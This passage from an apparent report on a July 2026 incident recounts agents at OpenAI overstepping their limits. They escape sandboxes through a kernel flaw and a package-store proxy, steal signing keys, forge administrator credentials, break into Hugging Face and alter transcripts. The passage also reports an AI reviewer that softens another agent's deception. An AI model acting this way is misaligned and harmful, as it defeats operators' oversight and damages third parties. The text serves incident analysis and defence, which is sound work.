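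Transcripts take far longer. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million tokens, reading them all would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Language models can read fast enough to keep up with many agents at once. By their last visit to OpenAI, the investigators could use up to 400 million tokens a minute, about 16 times the rate at which the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote. The investigators found it much harder to tell whether the models had understood what they read.

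### How the investigators worked

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish monitoring agents while they run from investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators have more time and already know that something went wrong, but they depend on the records that remain. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spread their six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of model credits that the company provided.

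Wijk and colleagues' early evidence was badly incomplete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much these covered, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

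For the last visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action behind them, and linked six more to an agent or its script but not to a precise action. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With a sample of only 100, the true share could be slightly below 95%, but it is clearly higher than for the first set.

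After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. The fuller set showed which agents had written and read each message, so they could reconstruct the large joint projects. An operator that stores messages and transcripts separately, with no way to match them, would have the same difficulty judging its agents' coordination.

This was harder because the transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators found places where an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. When they tested the estimates against about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Recording the time of every action would have been simple and saved them this work.

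Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators had them search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and rate the importance of what they found. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to go through many of the results on joint projects or team structures.

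The AI agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the write-up might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

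Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in the model's analysis, but they are not confident they would have caught any. They also worry that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating could have made the model more likely to side with other agents. Its summaries may therefore make the July agents look better intentioned, or better organised, than they were.

Some findings depend on the model's judgment much more than others. The message count comes from text rules that anyone with the data could rerun, and a person can check a traced message by looking up the action behind it. Explanations of why agents joined the attack are less certain, because the model had to interpret long and often cryptic reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, although OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and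 monitors read.

Another company's model could repeat the most important searches, though it might share some of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors. People could also read a small random sample of transcripts in full, without seeing the model's summaries first. Even ten transcripts of two million tokens each would take 1,000 hours to read, at 50 hours per million tokens, but the investigators could then estimate how often the model had misjudged what an agent was doing.

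## Separating, identifying and stopping agents

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator still has to find the agents responsible and stop them. Until then, how much damage they can do depends on what they can reach. An agent meets limits on its reach in roughly this order: its sandbox, its credentials, the services it shares with other agents, the network beyond them, its quotas and the channels it may use to contact other agents. Each limit prevents some useful work as well as some harm. OpenAI's agents got around several of these limits in July 2026.

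### The sandbox

A sandbox blocks an agent's access to other agents' files and to the host machine. OpenAI gave each research run its own container, but on 19 July agents noticed a publicly known flaw in the kernel beneath their container and used it to take control of the host. This supports Cognition's advice to use virtual machines instead of containers. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, and this overhead accumulates for an operator that runs thousands of short tasks. Agents on separate machines also can't share a folder the way Codex subagents do, so they have to exchange work through a repository or some other service.

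Virtual machines can also fail to contain agents. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When one of them then tried to reach the internet, a separate network control blocked it, but the agent got out through the package store, which had its own connection.

### One credential or a thousand

*Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises against ever sharing credentials, which OpenAI's agents did for the package store. An operator with 1,000 agents who followed this advice would give each agent its own credential, perhaps one that expires after an hour, instead of having them all share one.

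| | One shared credential | 1,000 separate one-hour credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows the same name for every agent, so staff need other records to find the one responsible. | The log points to one agent, unless another has taken its credential. |
| Revocation | Cancelling it cuts off all 1,000 agents. | Cancelling one leaves 999 agents working. |
| Damage from a leak | Whoever has it can reach everything that any of the agents needs, until someone cancels it. | Whoever has it can reach what one agent needs, for at most an hour. |

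The difference in damage can be very large. If each agent needs one folder and the shared credential lasts 30 days, a leak exposes up to

1,000 folders × 720 hours = 720,000 folder-hours

When each agent has its own credential that opens one folder and expires after an hour, a leaked credential exposes one folder for an hour. A credential that opened all 1,000 folders would expose all of them for that hour, so short lifetimes give only part of the benefit. The operator also has to restrict each credential to what its agent needs, which is hard when nobody knows in advance what that will be.

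Separate credentials take more work to manage. If all 1,000 agents work around the clock, the operator has to issue 24,000 credentials a day, and a fault in the issuing system can halt every agent. Agents can also attack that system. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its credentials, which let them make valid administrator credentials. Expiry dates don't stop an agent that can do this, because it can replace each credential when it expires.

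Removing a shared credential helps only if the service then refuses requests without a proper one. OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents used it as a first step towards administrator rights. But on 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens for the rebuilt store. These were valid for a year, far longer than any of the agents' runs.

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, including someone who finds one that an agent left in a log. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key, which the holder must use to sign each request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The method would be less useful against cooperating agents, since one could sign requests for another.

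### Shared services and the network behind them

Agents may be able to use a shared package store to pass data to each other, because it can keep what they send, and to reach the internet, because it can fetch things for them. An operator can stop them from passing data through the store by making it read-only and giving each agent a private layer for its changes, which is deleted when the run ends. An agent that has spent an hour compiling a library then can't share it, and others may have to repeat the work. The measure fails if agents can still see traces of each other's requests, such as a record of downloads.

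The second problem is indirect access. An agent allowed to contact only the package store can also reach anything the store can contact on its behalf. If the store can contact 20 public registries, the agent can in effect send requests to 21 places. If the store can be made to fetch any address, the agent can reach most of the internet. OpenAI's agents first got out this way on 26 May, and reached the internet through the store again on 8 July, after the rebuild.

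Blocking the internet completely severely hinders agents that need documentation or current data. It can also make a task impossible, as with the spreadsheet task of 8 May, which led an agent to attack the store. An operator that tightens network access should therefore check which tasks agents can still complete.

A controlled web cache is a compromise that lets agents read pages while the operator sets central rules about where they go. But it is difficult to allow reading without also allowing some writing. The wiki agents edited pages with the type of request meant for reading them. On 26 May, other OpenAI agents went through the company's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, using access tokens that users of the site had exposed. They then set up a small program there that forwarded their requests to other sites.

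### Quotas

A quota on requests can prevent agents from overloading a service, as they did when the package store failed on 4 July. It is less effective at stopping agents from messaging each other, which uses little capacity. Agents on the July board each posted an average of only about 12 messages and files a day. A limit of 20 new folders a day would have let the average agent post all its messages, though sending a file split into 1,000 pieces would have taken 50 days. Hardly any agent needs to create folders in a package store, so the operator could have set the limit at zero.

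Quotas on time and tokens limit how long an agent can search for a way out, but they also stop agents that need days for a legitimate task. A quota doesn't necessarily end a project, either. PHASEONE10841's research continued after it handed its notes to a successor with a larger budget.

Agents that can start other agents need a quota for the whole family. If each agent may start ten subagents and this goes three levels deep, one request can produce

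1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents

without any agent exceeding its own limit. To enforce a limit on the total, the operator has to record which agent started which.

Operators can let agents ask a person for an exception. If 1,000 agents each ask once an hour, a request arrives every 3.6 seconds on average. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, much as users worn down by repeated login prompts eventually let an attacker in. It would be better to approve a plan of permitted actions before the run and reserve individual requests for rare, serious cases.

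### Permitted channels

An operator can restrict agents' communication to a channel that it can read and close. This makes their cooperation easier to follow but somewhat slower and less flexible. Agents may still communicate elsewhere. OpenAI's models, for example, looked for peers even when they did not have the official collaboration tool.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that websites and other services give agents a separate entrance, called an agent channel. If harmful instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a service could close this entrance and stay open to people. The channel is one example of "agent infrastructure", the paper's term for systems outside the agents that shape what agents do. The paper compares such systems to traffic lights, which make roads safer without retraining drivers.

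An agent channel works only if most agents use it. Services could encourage this by giving agents faster access and higher limits there than on the pages meant for people. Chan and colleagues point out that this may become harder as agents improve, because an agent that can use the ordinary website has less need for a separate channel.

### What an agent's identity has to include

If an agent is harming a service, the service's operator needs to know which agent to block and whom to contact. A useful identifier has to bind the agent's instance to its model, the organisation that deployed it and the authority it has been given. A name like "agent-07" is not enough, since any agent can choose it.

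Including the instance in an agent's identifier shows which running copy acted and, ideally, which agent started it. Including the model lets an investigator find other agents that may have the same fault. Naming the deploying organisation shows who can explain the task and answer for it. The identifier should also state the agent's authority, meaning what it may do, on whose behalf and until when. Without that, the identifier would show who sent an agent to a payroll database, but not whether the agent had permission to change salaries.

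Chan and colleagues define an agent ID as a unique identifier for an instance, to which other information can be attached. They compare it with the process numbers that let an operating system monitor or stop one running program without affecting the rest. Connecting an agent to a person or company requires verifying that party's identity and then linking it to the agent. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only for a good reason, as with a car's number plate.

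OAuth, a common standard for access tokens, already lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. But each OAuth token belongs to one service. If an agent splits a harmful job among five subagents that use five different services, the tokens do not show that the subagents are connected. An agent ID could link the subagents to the agent that started them.

Authority should also shrink, or at least not grow, as agents delegate work. If A₁ is the set of actions that the user permits and A₂ to Aₙ are the sets that each agent in the chain passes on, the last agent should be able to do only

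A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

which means the actions that everybody in the chain has permitted. For example, an engineer may have access to the payroll and ten code repositories, give an agent access to the repositories, and have it start a subagent for one of them. The subagent should then be able to reach only that repository, even if it asks another agent for the payroll.

An ID can also carry certificates, such as a statement that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. These are only as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. Thieves can also steal IDs, and attackers can use them to pick out valuable agents.

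### Standards in late 2026

Many of the technical parts already exist, at least for companies that control their own agents. The table follows NIST's account.

| Standard or project | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own cryptographic identity | Available |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user or company grant limited access | Available, and part of MCP |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a private key | Available |
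| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry limits on authority along a chain of people and agents | In development |
| FIDO's work on agents | Binds an agent's login to a consumer's identity | Early |

There is less agreement on how to combine these parts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how to do it. The paper consists largely of questions, such as whether an identity should last for one task or permanently, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action. Another is whether a user who is allowed to see each of several sources should also be allowed to see what an agent learns by combining them.

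The paper received over 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, still calls the demonstration project "planned". Meanwhile, NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting access tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), these cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. NIST was still setting out principles for agents in October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The industry has its own guidance, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), but agreeing on advice is not enough for companies that want agents to recognise each other's identities.

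NIST's project will also exclude the hardest case at first, which is outside agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an organisation, so it would not help the moderator of DSEWiki, who found thousands of strangers' posts on the site. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unknown agent to its session without requiring every agent to register. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its records for the session that contains it. In tests on real agents, simple marker text led to almost perfect detection when nobody was trying to avoid it. For hostile users, the method puts the marker in the meaning of the text, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its task. The method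 needs the provider's cooperation, and an agent running on someone's own computer may have no provider with records to search.

### Why stopping the agents is not enough

A stopped agent can't send anything new, but later agents can still read what it wrote and use the accounts it created and the files it left. OpenAI found in early July that clearing all of this has limits too.

The company took the package store offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and brought a rebuilt store into service at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the old message board. At 16:01 on 8 July, less than 63 hours later, an agent created the first message on a new board. The rebuilt store still let agents create folders, and the agents still had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also trained the model behind these agents while the first board was in use, so any habits the model learned from that period remained in its weights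 after the board was erased.

On 19 July, in a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model searched the store's cache and found material left over from the earlier attack, including the store's encrypted signing key and what they needed to decrypt it. They used these to make themselves a new administrator credential. They had different training from the agents in that attack and did not need to exchange messages with them, because the files were still accessible. This was the opposite of the problem after 6 July, when OpenAI had cleared the messages but the model's habits remained.

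### What a full stop requires

To stop a group of agents completely, an operator has to find all the related runs, halt them, revoke their access, and save a copy of what they shared before clearing it. OpenAI's response from 19 July shows how much work this can take.

| Step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Find related runs | Traced the alert to ExploitGym. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. |
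| Halt them | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July and blocked all new ones by 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. |
| Revoke access | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut the sandboxes' network access. |
| Preserve and clear shared state | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, preserved and removed files from an outside account, and rebuilt the affected cluster and its storage. |

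Blocking new launches first makes sense, because otherwise a scheduler may replace each agent that staff stop. The operator should then stop all the agents together, because stopping 1,000 agents at ten a minute takes 100 minutes, and those still running could warn others or leave instructions. Identifiers linking each agent to its model, task and parent would make the list of runs easier to compile. The version OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it.

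Revoking access has to cover anything the agents took or created, as well as the credentials the operator gave them. If the agents may have copied a signing key, the operator must replace the key and reject everything signed with it. Otherwise, anyone with a copy can make new credentials after the old ones expire.

If an operator deletes a message board immediately, it may never learn who used it, but leaving the board up for investigators may let new agents find it. The operator can avoid both problems by blocking agents' access, copying the data to storage that no agent can reach, and then clearing the original along with caches and backups. Before restarting, staff can test the new environment by having one agent try to leave text and another try to find it.

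Some of the shared state may belong to others. OpenAI's agents kept files in a stranger's account and took credentials that only Hugging Face could cancel. Chan and colleagues also suggest rollbacks, systems that cancel or undo an agent's actions. A rollback could restore a changed database but could not make people forget private data they had already read. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tools for detecting and repairing harm from agents are less mature than other agent infrastructure. NIST plans recommendations on responding to AI misuse and malfunctions, separate from its guidance on cyberattacks against AI.

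### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first removed the package store from its research sandboxes. Its longer-term plan requires risky code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another for the whole cluster. The riskiest workloads must not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for particular needs. Neither agents nor the services they use should be able to change these limits.

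The controls have to be independent because a single route can otherwise defeat several at once. Suppose a sandbox and a network control each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of cases. If a shared service also offers a way around both controls in 0.5% of cases, the total risk is about 0.5%, or 50 times as high. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes can still reach.

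OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a certain type, model or task, and a system that ends tests automatically if staff do not answer an urgent alert. The company will regularly use its own models to attack its defences, since later changes can reopen a gap that engineers have closed. It also plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels.

These measures address the main failures in July. But the published plan covers keeping agents off the internet in much more detail than preventing one agent from leaving text for another. Agents could still build a message board in a service with no outside connection, and the first harm would be to OpenAI's own tests.

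### The test with production settings

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, the company's commercial system prompt and harness made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely than they were with the short, generic prompts common in its research. Codex's system prompt, for example, includes instructions for agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

A more than 100-fold reduction suggests that the July agents behaved badly partly because of how OpenAI ran them. But OpenAI writes only that the rate "can drop" by this much, without giving the underlying rates, the number of runs or the range of results. It names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the published result does not show which of them caused the drop.

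The experiment measured attacks on infrastructure, not communication, so agents with production settings might still set up a message board. The agents that joined the July attack could read requests from other agents that were already breaking the rules, and OpenAI does not say whether the agents in the test could do the same. The finding also covers only one set of cybersecurity tasks and OpenAI's own settings, so it may not apply to a customer who writes different instructions or to another company's model.

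It also does not make OpenAI's research runs safe, because many of them omit production safeguards. Those runs depend on the sandbox and network repairs instead.

Finally, the reduction applies to each agent, while the risk to an outside company depends on the whole group. If 10% of agents attacked infrastructure under research settings, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.1%. (The 10% is only an illustration.) Among 10,000 agents, that is still

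10,000 × 0.001 = 10 agents

and one of them could be enough if it can tell the others what it has found.

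## What providers, cloud hosts and users can each control

OpenAI could shut down its July agents because it ran all of them. A company whose agents trade with other companies' agents can shut down only its own. Reid and colleagues base their August 2026 framework for the Australian government on this difference. Its three tiers depend on the rules that all the agents in a group share.

### Three tiers of governance

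| Tier | Who sets the rules | What an organisation can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which deploys every agent | Nothing is out of reach in principle |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they have all joined | Inspect, change or stop the others' agents, test the whole system alone, or undo a deal alone |
| Open environment | Nobody | Also rely on common rules, a trusted go-between or a process for disputes |

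When agents' work involves several organisations, each has to rely on the others' promises instead of direct control. A company can restore its own database after an agent's mistake, but it can't recall goods that a supplier has already shipped. It has to ask the supplier, whose staff answer at human speed even if the agents made the deal in seconds. Such arrangements can still work well. Reid and colleagues compare them to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both national regulators follow the rules of an international aviation body.

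In an open environment, an organisation may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for every 88 agents. A hundred good reviews from different agents on such a site could all come from one owner. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in open environments to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker. Organisations can also give their own agents a very narrow job, such as answering customers from a fixed set of documents, so that a hostile agent has little to exploit.

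A company can move between tiers without noticing. If it builds a service bot for human customers and one customer sends an agent instead, the bot is dealing with an agent the company doesn't govern and never tested the bot with.

The tiers show who can act, but not whether they will. In July 2026, OpenAI had every power that singular governance offers, and its agents still ran a message board for days. The agents also went outside that tier when they broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any arrangement. The framework is most useful to an organisation deciding whether to connect its agents to another organisation's, and less useful for judging how well it runs its own.

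Some gaps remain however careful each organisation is. No company can issue identities that all the others will accept. Websites had a similar problem with encryption certificates until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing them automatically and for free, but nobody has taken on that job for agents. One company also can't halt a fault that is spreading through several marketplaces and tool directories. If an operator called a general halt and interrupted other people's business, it is unclear what legal protection it would have. Companies tend to keep quiet about failures they catch internally, so others can't learn from them. Harm sometimes results from many individually reasonable actions, and then nobody can trace it to one agent, even with perfect records.

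### Who can see, change and stop an agent

Reid and colleagues treat a company and the provider of its agent as jointly deploying one agent. This is convenient for studying how agents interact, but it hides a division between the two that matters when something goes wrong. The table assumes a common arrangement in which the provider runs the model and harness on a cloud host's machines.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
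|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, tool calls and chains of thought, within its privacy terms | The model, the harness and the default limits | One session, one customer's agents, or a model everywhere |
| Cloud host | Who pays, which machines they use, and how heavily | The machines, the network and the terms of service | A machine or an account, but rarely one agent among many |
| Deploying organisation | Its agents' tasks, actions and results, and as much of the reasoning as the provider shows | Instructions, data, permissions and spending limits | Its own agents and their access |
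| User | The answer, and whatever progress the product displays | The request, and access to the user's own accounts | The user's own task, if the product allows it |

The party that best understands the purpose of a task often knows little about how the agent carries it out. When an agent orders 40 mattresses, for example, the provider can read the order but doesn't know how many beds the user has, and the user, who could tell whether the order makes sense, may never see it.

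The entries in the table also depend on who runs the harness and who owns the data centre. If the deploying organisation runs the harness on its own computers, the provider sees only what the harness sends to the model, and the organisation has to keep the full log itself. If the provider owns the data centre, it is also the cloud host, and there is no separate company to check what it does.

The table omits the operator of a shared service, such as a marketplace, because it controls none of the agents. The operator can still be the most important party, since the agents interact through its service.

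### Duplicate orders in a marketplace

Suppose a hotel group's agent buys from a wholesaler's agent through an online marketplace. The agents come from different providers but run on the same cloud. They agree on 40 mattresses at $250 each, and the hotel group's agent places an order for $10,000. The marketplace records it, but the confirmation is late. The hotel group's agent assumes the order failed and places it again under a new number. The wholesaler's agent hasn't received a confirmation either, so it enters the agreed sale itself.

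The marketplace now has three orders, totaling 120 mattresses and $30,000. The hotel group had limited its agent to $12,000 per order, and each order is within the limit. Neither agent did anything unusual, because programs normally retry when they don't get a reply.

The marketplace is in the best position to notice the duplicate orders, because it can see three orders for the same goods between the same companies within minutes, though it has to be looking for repeats. The hotel group may find out only when the invoices arrive, and the wholesaler when its stock runs short. Each provider could find its own agent's part in the orders in its records, but a repeated request gives it no reason to look. The cloud host would almost certainly notice nothing, even with both agents running on its cloud. It can tell only that two customers' machines exchanged encrypted data with a marketplace, and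 three orders use hardly any computing power.

Stopping the agents would not cancel the orders they have already placed. The cloud host could switch off both companies' machines, but that would interrupt all the companies' other work and still leave 120 mattresses on order. The marketplace can freeze the orders, and the wholesaler can hold the shipment. Both are better remedies, but they only work before the lorry leaves.

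The records are in at least five places. The hotel group's log shows one failed order and one successful one, while the marketplace's shows two valid orders from the same agent. Neither log was falsified. They differ because the buying agent counted a missing confirmation as a failure. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can mean different things by the same word, such as "deadline" or "authorised", even when their agents exchange data in a fixed format. They recommend that each company sign its part of the record and that all use a common identity system, so investigators can join the parts and detect later changes. A signature shows that a company stands behind its record, but not that the record is correct.

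A prior agreement could have prevented the whole episode by requiring a single reference number for each agreed sale and having the marketplace treat any further order with that number as a repeat. The agreement should also settle when an order becomes binding, whose records decide a dispute, how long everyone keeps them, who pays for returns, and which person at each company can approve a cancellation at short notice.

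Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, during which either side can cancel. This has a cost, because it delays every honest order too. Suppose one order in 1,000 is a duplicate and undoing it after shipping costs $600. A delay that catches every duplicate then saves an average of

$600 × 1/1,000 = $0.60 per order

so it is worthwhile only if waiting costs less than 60 cents. If the marketplace instead delays only orders that look like repeats, and one in five of those really is a duplicate, the saving is $600 × 1/5 = $120 for each delayed order. A short hold on suspicious orders is therefore much easier to justify than a hold on everything.

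Reid and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a reference number would not help with. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, which the seller's agent had no way to know about. To prevent this, the buying agent should check its authority again immediately before it commits, and both agents should confirm the terms in a form that a person can review. The marketplace's rules should also state in advance which side bears the loss when an agent exceeds a limit that the other side couldn't see.

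### Cloud hosts as gatekeepers

Because a few cloud hosts supply machines to many AI companies, some researchers have proposed using the hosts as a checkpoint. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that hosts verify who their customers are, as banks must. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went further and gave hosts four roles. A host would protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify that large customers were doing what they claimed, and cut off those that broke the rules.

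Enforcement is the easiest role for a cloud host to carry out. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that a host can restrict or shut off rented computing power at any time, which a chip maker can't do with a chip it has sold. Verification is harder. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts already know who pays, which machines a customer rents and for how long. Many also measure power use, network traffic between machines and how busy the chips are. From this, a host can estimate how much computation a customer has used and can probably tell whether the customer is training a large model or running one.

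Cloud hosts design their services so that they normally can't inspect a customer's code or data. A host can close an account, but it can't single out one misbehaving model inside it without inspecting code or data it has promised not to inspect. Even rough distinctions between kinds of model are imperfect. In research settings, automated classifiers were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of AI model a customer's machines were running. Heim and colleagues caution that real data centres are more varied, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

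Their proposal was aimed at the few companies able to train or run the most advanced models, and it left out services that sell ready-made AI, which many businesses use to get their agents. It also fits cooperating agents poorly. To a host, 10,000 agents working on a mathematical proof look much like 10,000 agents attacking a website, since both are a large model running at scale. Checking identities would not have helped in July 2026 either, because the customer behind the agents was OpenAI, a well-known company.

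Agents are also easier to spread across several hosts than a training run is. Heim and colleagues argue that a company would struggle to hide the training of a next-generation model by dividing it among hosts, partly because it might need more than ten hosts and because training works best when the chips are close together. Agents mostly exchange short texts, so a group could be split evenly across five hosts with little loss of speed, and each host would see only a fifth of the group.

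Hosts could help most by keeping records. The moderator of DSEWiki could not tell who was renting the Microsoft cloud addresses behind the agents' posts, but Microsoft could have looked this up and forwarded a complaint without reading any of its customer's data. A rule requiring hosts to pass on such complaints quickly would place little burden on them and would have been useful in this kind of case.

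Asking hosts to inspect their customers' work would catch more, but at a serious risk to confidentiality, because hosts store medical records, trade secrets and the work of competing AI companies. Foreign customers also worry about who else might get access. Heim and colleagues cite a US surveillance law under which the government ordered Microsoft in 2022 to give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. They hope that confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the host, will let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest. For instance, proving which model a customer ran would help to enforce the model's licence, but would reveal little about what a group of agents had agreed to do with it.

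Acting as gatekeepers would also give cloud hosts more power in a market that is already concentrated. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers only very large customers, but they acknowledge that compliance costs could keep smaller hosts out. The conflict of interest seems to me a bigger problem than the paperwork would be for small firms.

Google runs AI models in its own data centres, and in 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their hosts. When a host profits from a customer it is supposed to check, both gain if the host ignores violations. A host that sells its own agents could also gain by cutting off a rival. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and a way for customers to appeal.

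Governments have adopted only parts of this. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would require cloud hosts to reveal foreign customers' names and internet addresses and report suspicious activity, according to Fortune (2024), which also reported that hosts objected to restrictions that allied countries did not share. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

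The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is meant instead to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports by renting machines in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the US agency in charge of export controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The requirement covers companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

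Hosts therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers, but the rule doesn't require them to monitor what agents do. Agents run by a Chinese company count towards the threshold and those run by an American company don't, regardless of whether they are dangerous.

Some customers want their host to see more of their agents' activity. Grannis reports that Google Cloud's customers were looking for better ways to know what their agents were doing, and expected the platform to provide part of the answer. Google sells a product called Agent Identity for this purpose. A customer that chooses such a tool has agreed to let the host see more, which avoids much of the confidentiality problem, but the operators who most need watching are the least likely to buy it.

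### What a small customer can ask for

A dental practice that rents an agent to order supplies can't negotiate with a large provider as an equal. It will probably have to accept standard terms, but it can compare products first. It can reasonably expect four things.

The practice should be able to set separate permissions for reading and making changes in each account the agent uses. Spending limits should cover total spending as well as each order. An agent with only a $500 limit per order could spend $10,000 in a day by placing 20 orders, which a daily limit of $800 would prevent. The limits should also cover any subagents the agent starts. The practice can require a person to approve large purchases. Reid and colleagues suggest testing such reviews with deliberate errors. For example, a manager might occasionally add an order for 500 boxes of gloves to see whether anyone objects.

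The practice should also get a log that it can download and read, showing the time of each action, the agent responsible, the person the agent was working for and any order number. It should check how long the provider keeps the log. If a marketplace accepts disputes for 60 days and the provider deletes its logs after 30, the practice will have no log to use as evidence in a dispute raised after day 30 unless it has saved a copy.

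The provider should promise to tell the practice promptly if somebody else has used its agent's access, if the agent has acted outside its permissions, or if a fault has affected its sessions. Large customers also depend on such notices, as OpenAI did in July as a customer of Hugging Face. But a contract helps only the people who have one, and the Modal customer whose sandbox OpenAI's agents took over may have had no agreement with OpenAI.

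Finally, the agent should have a stop control that also stops its subagents, ends their access and lists anything still pending, such as unshipped orders. Before relying on this control, the practice can test it by starting a harmless task, pressing stop and checking an hour later that nothing has continued.

A provider can fairly refuse to hand over other customers' logs or to guarantee that its agent will never make a mistake. It may also withhold the agent's full chain of thought, and a complete record of actions is more useful for most disputes. If a provider can't offer the basic terms, the practice can still protect itself by giving the agent a separate login and a prepaid card loaded with no more than the practice can afford to lose.

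## Law, liability and disclosure

People who have no contract with a provider, such as the moderator of DSEWiki, must rely on general law, which lawmakers and judges developed for harm done by people. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), the question of who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own was untested in August 2026. California and a group of campaign organisations each filed a lawsuit in November, but there has been no ruling in either case yet.

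### Negligence and defective products

Someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody could measure each one's share. That would matter little in a claim against OpenAI, which ran them all, because the court would have to decide whether the company's carelessness caused the break-in.

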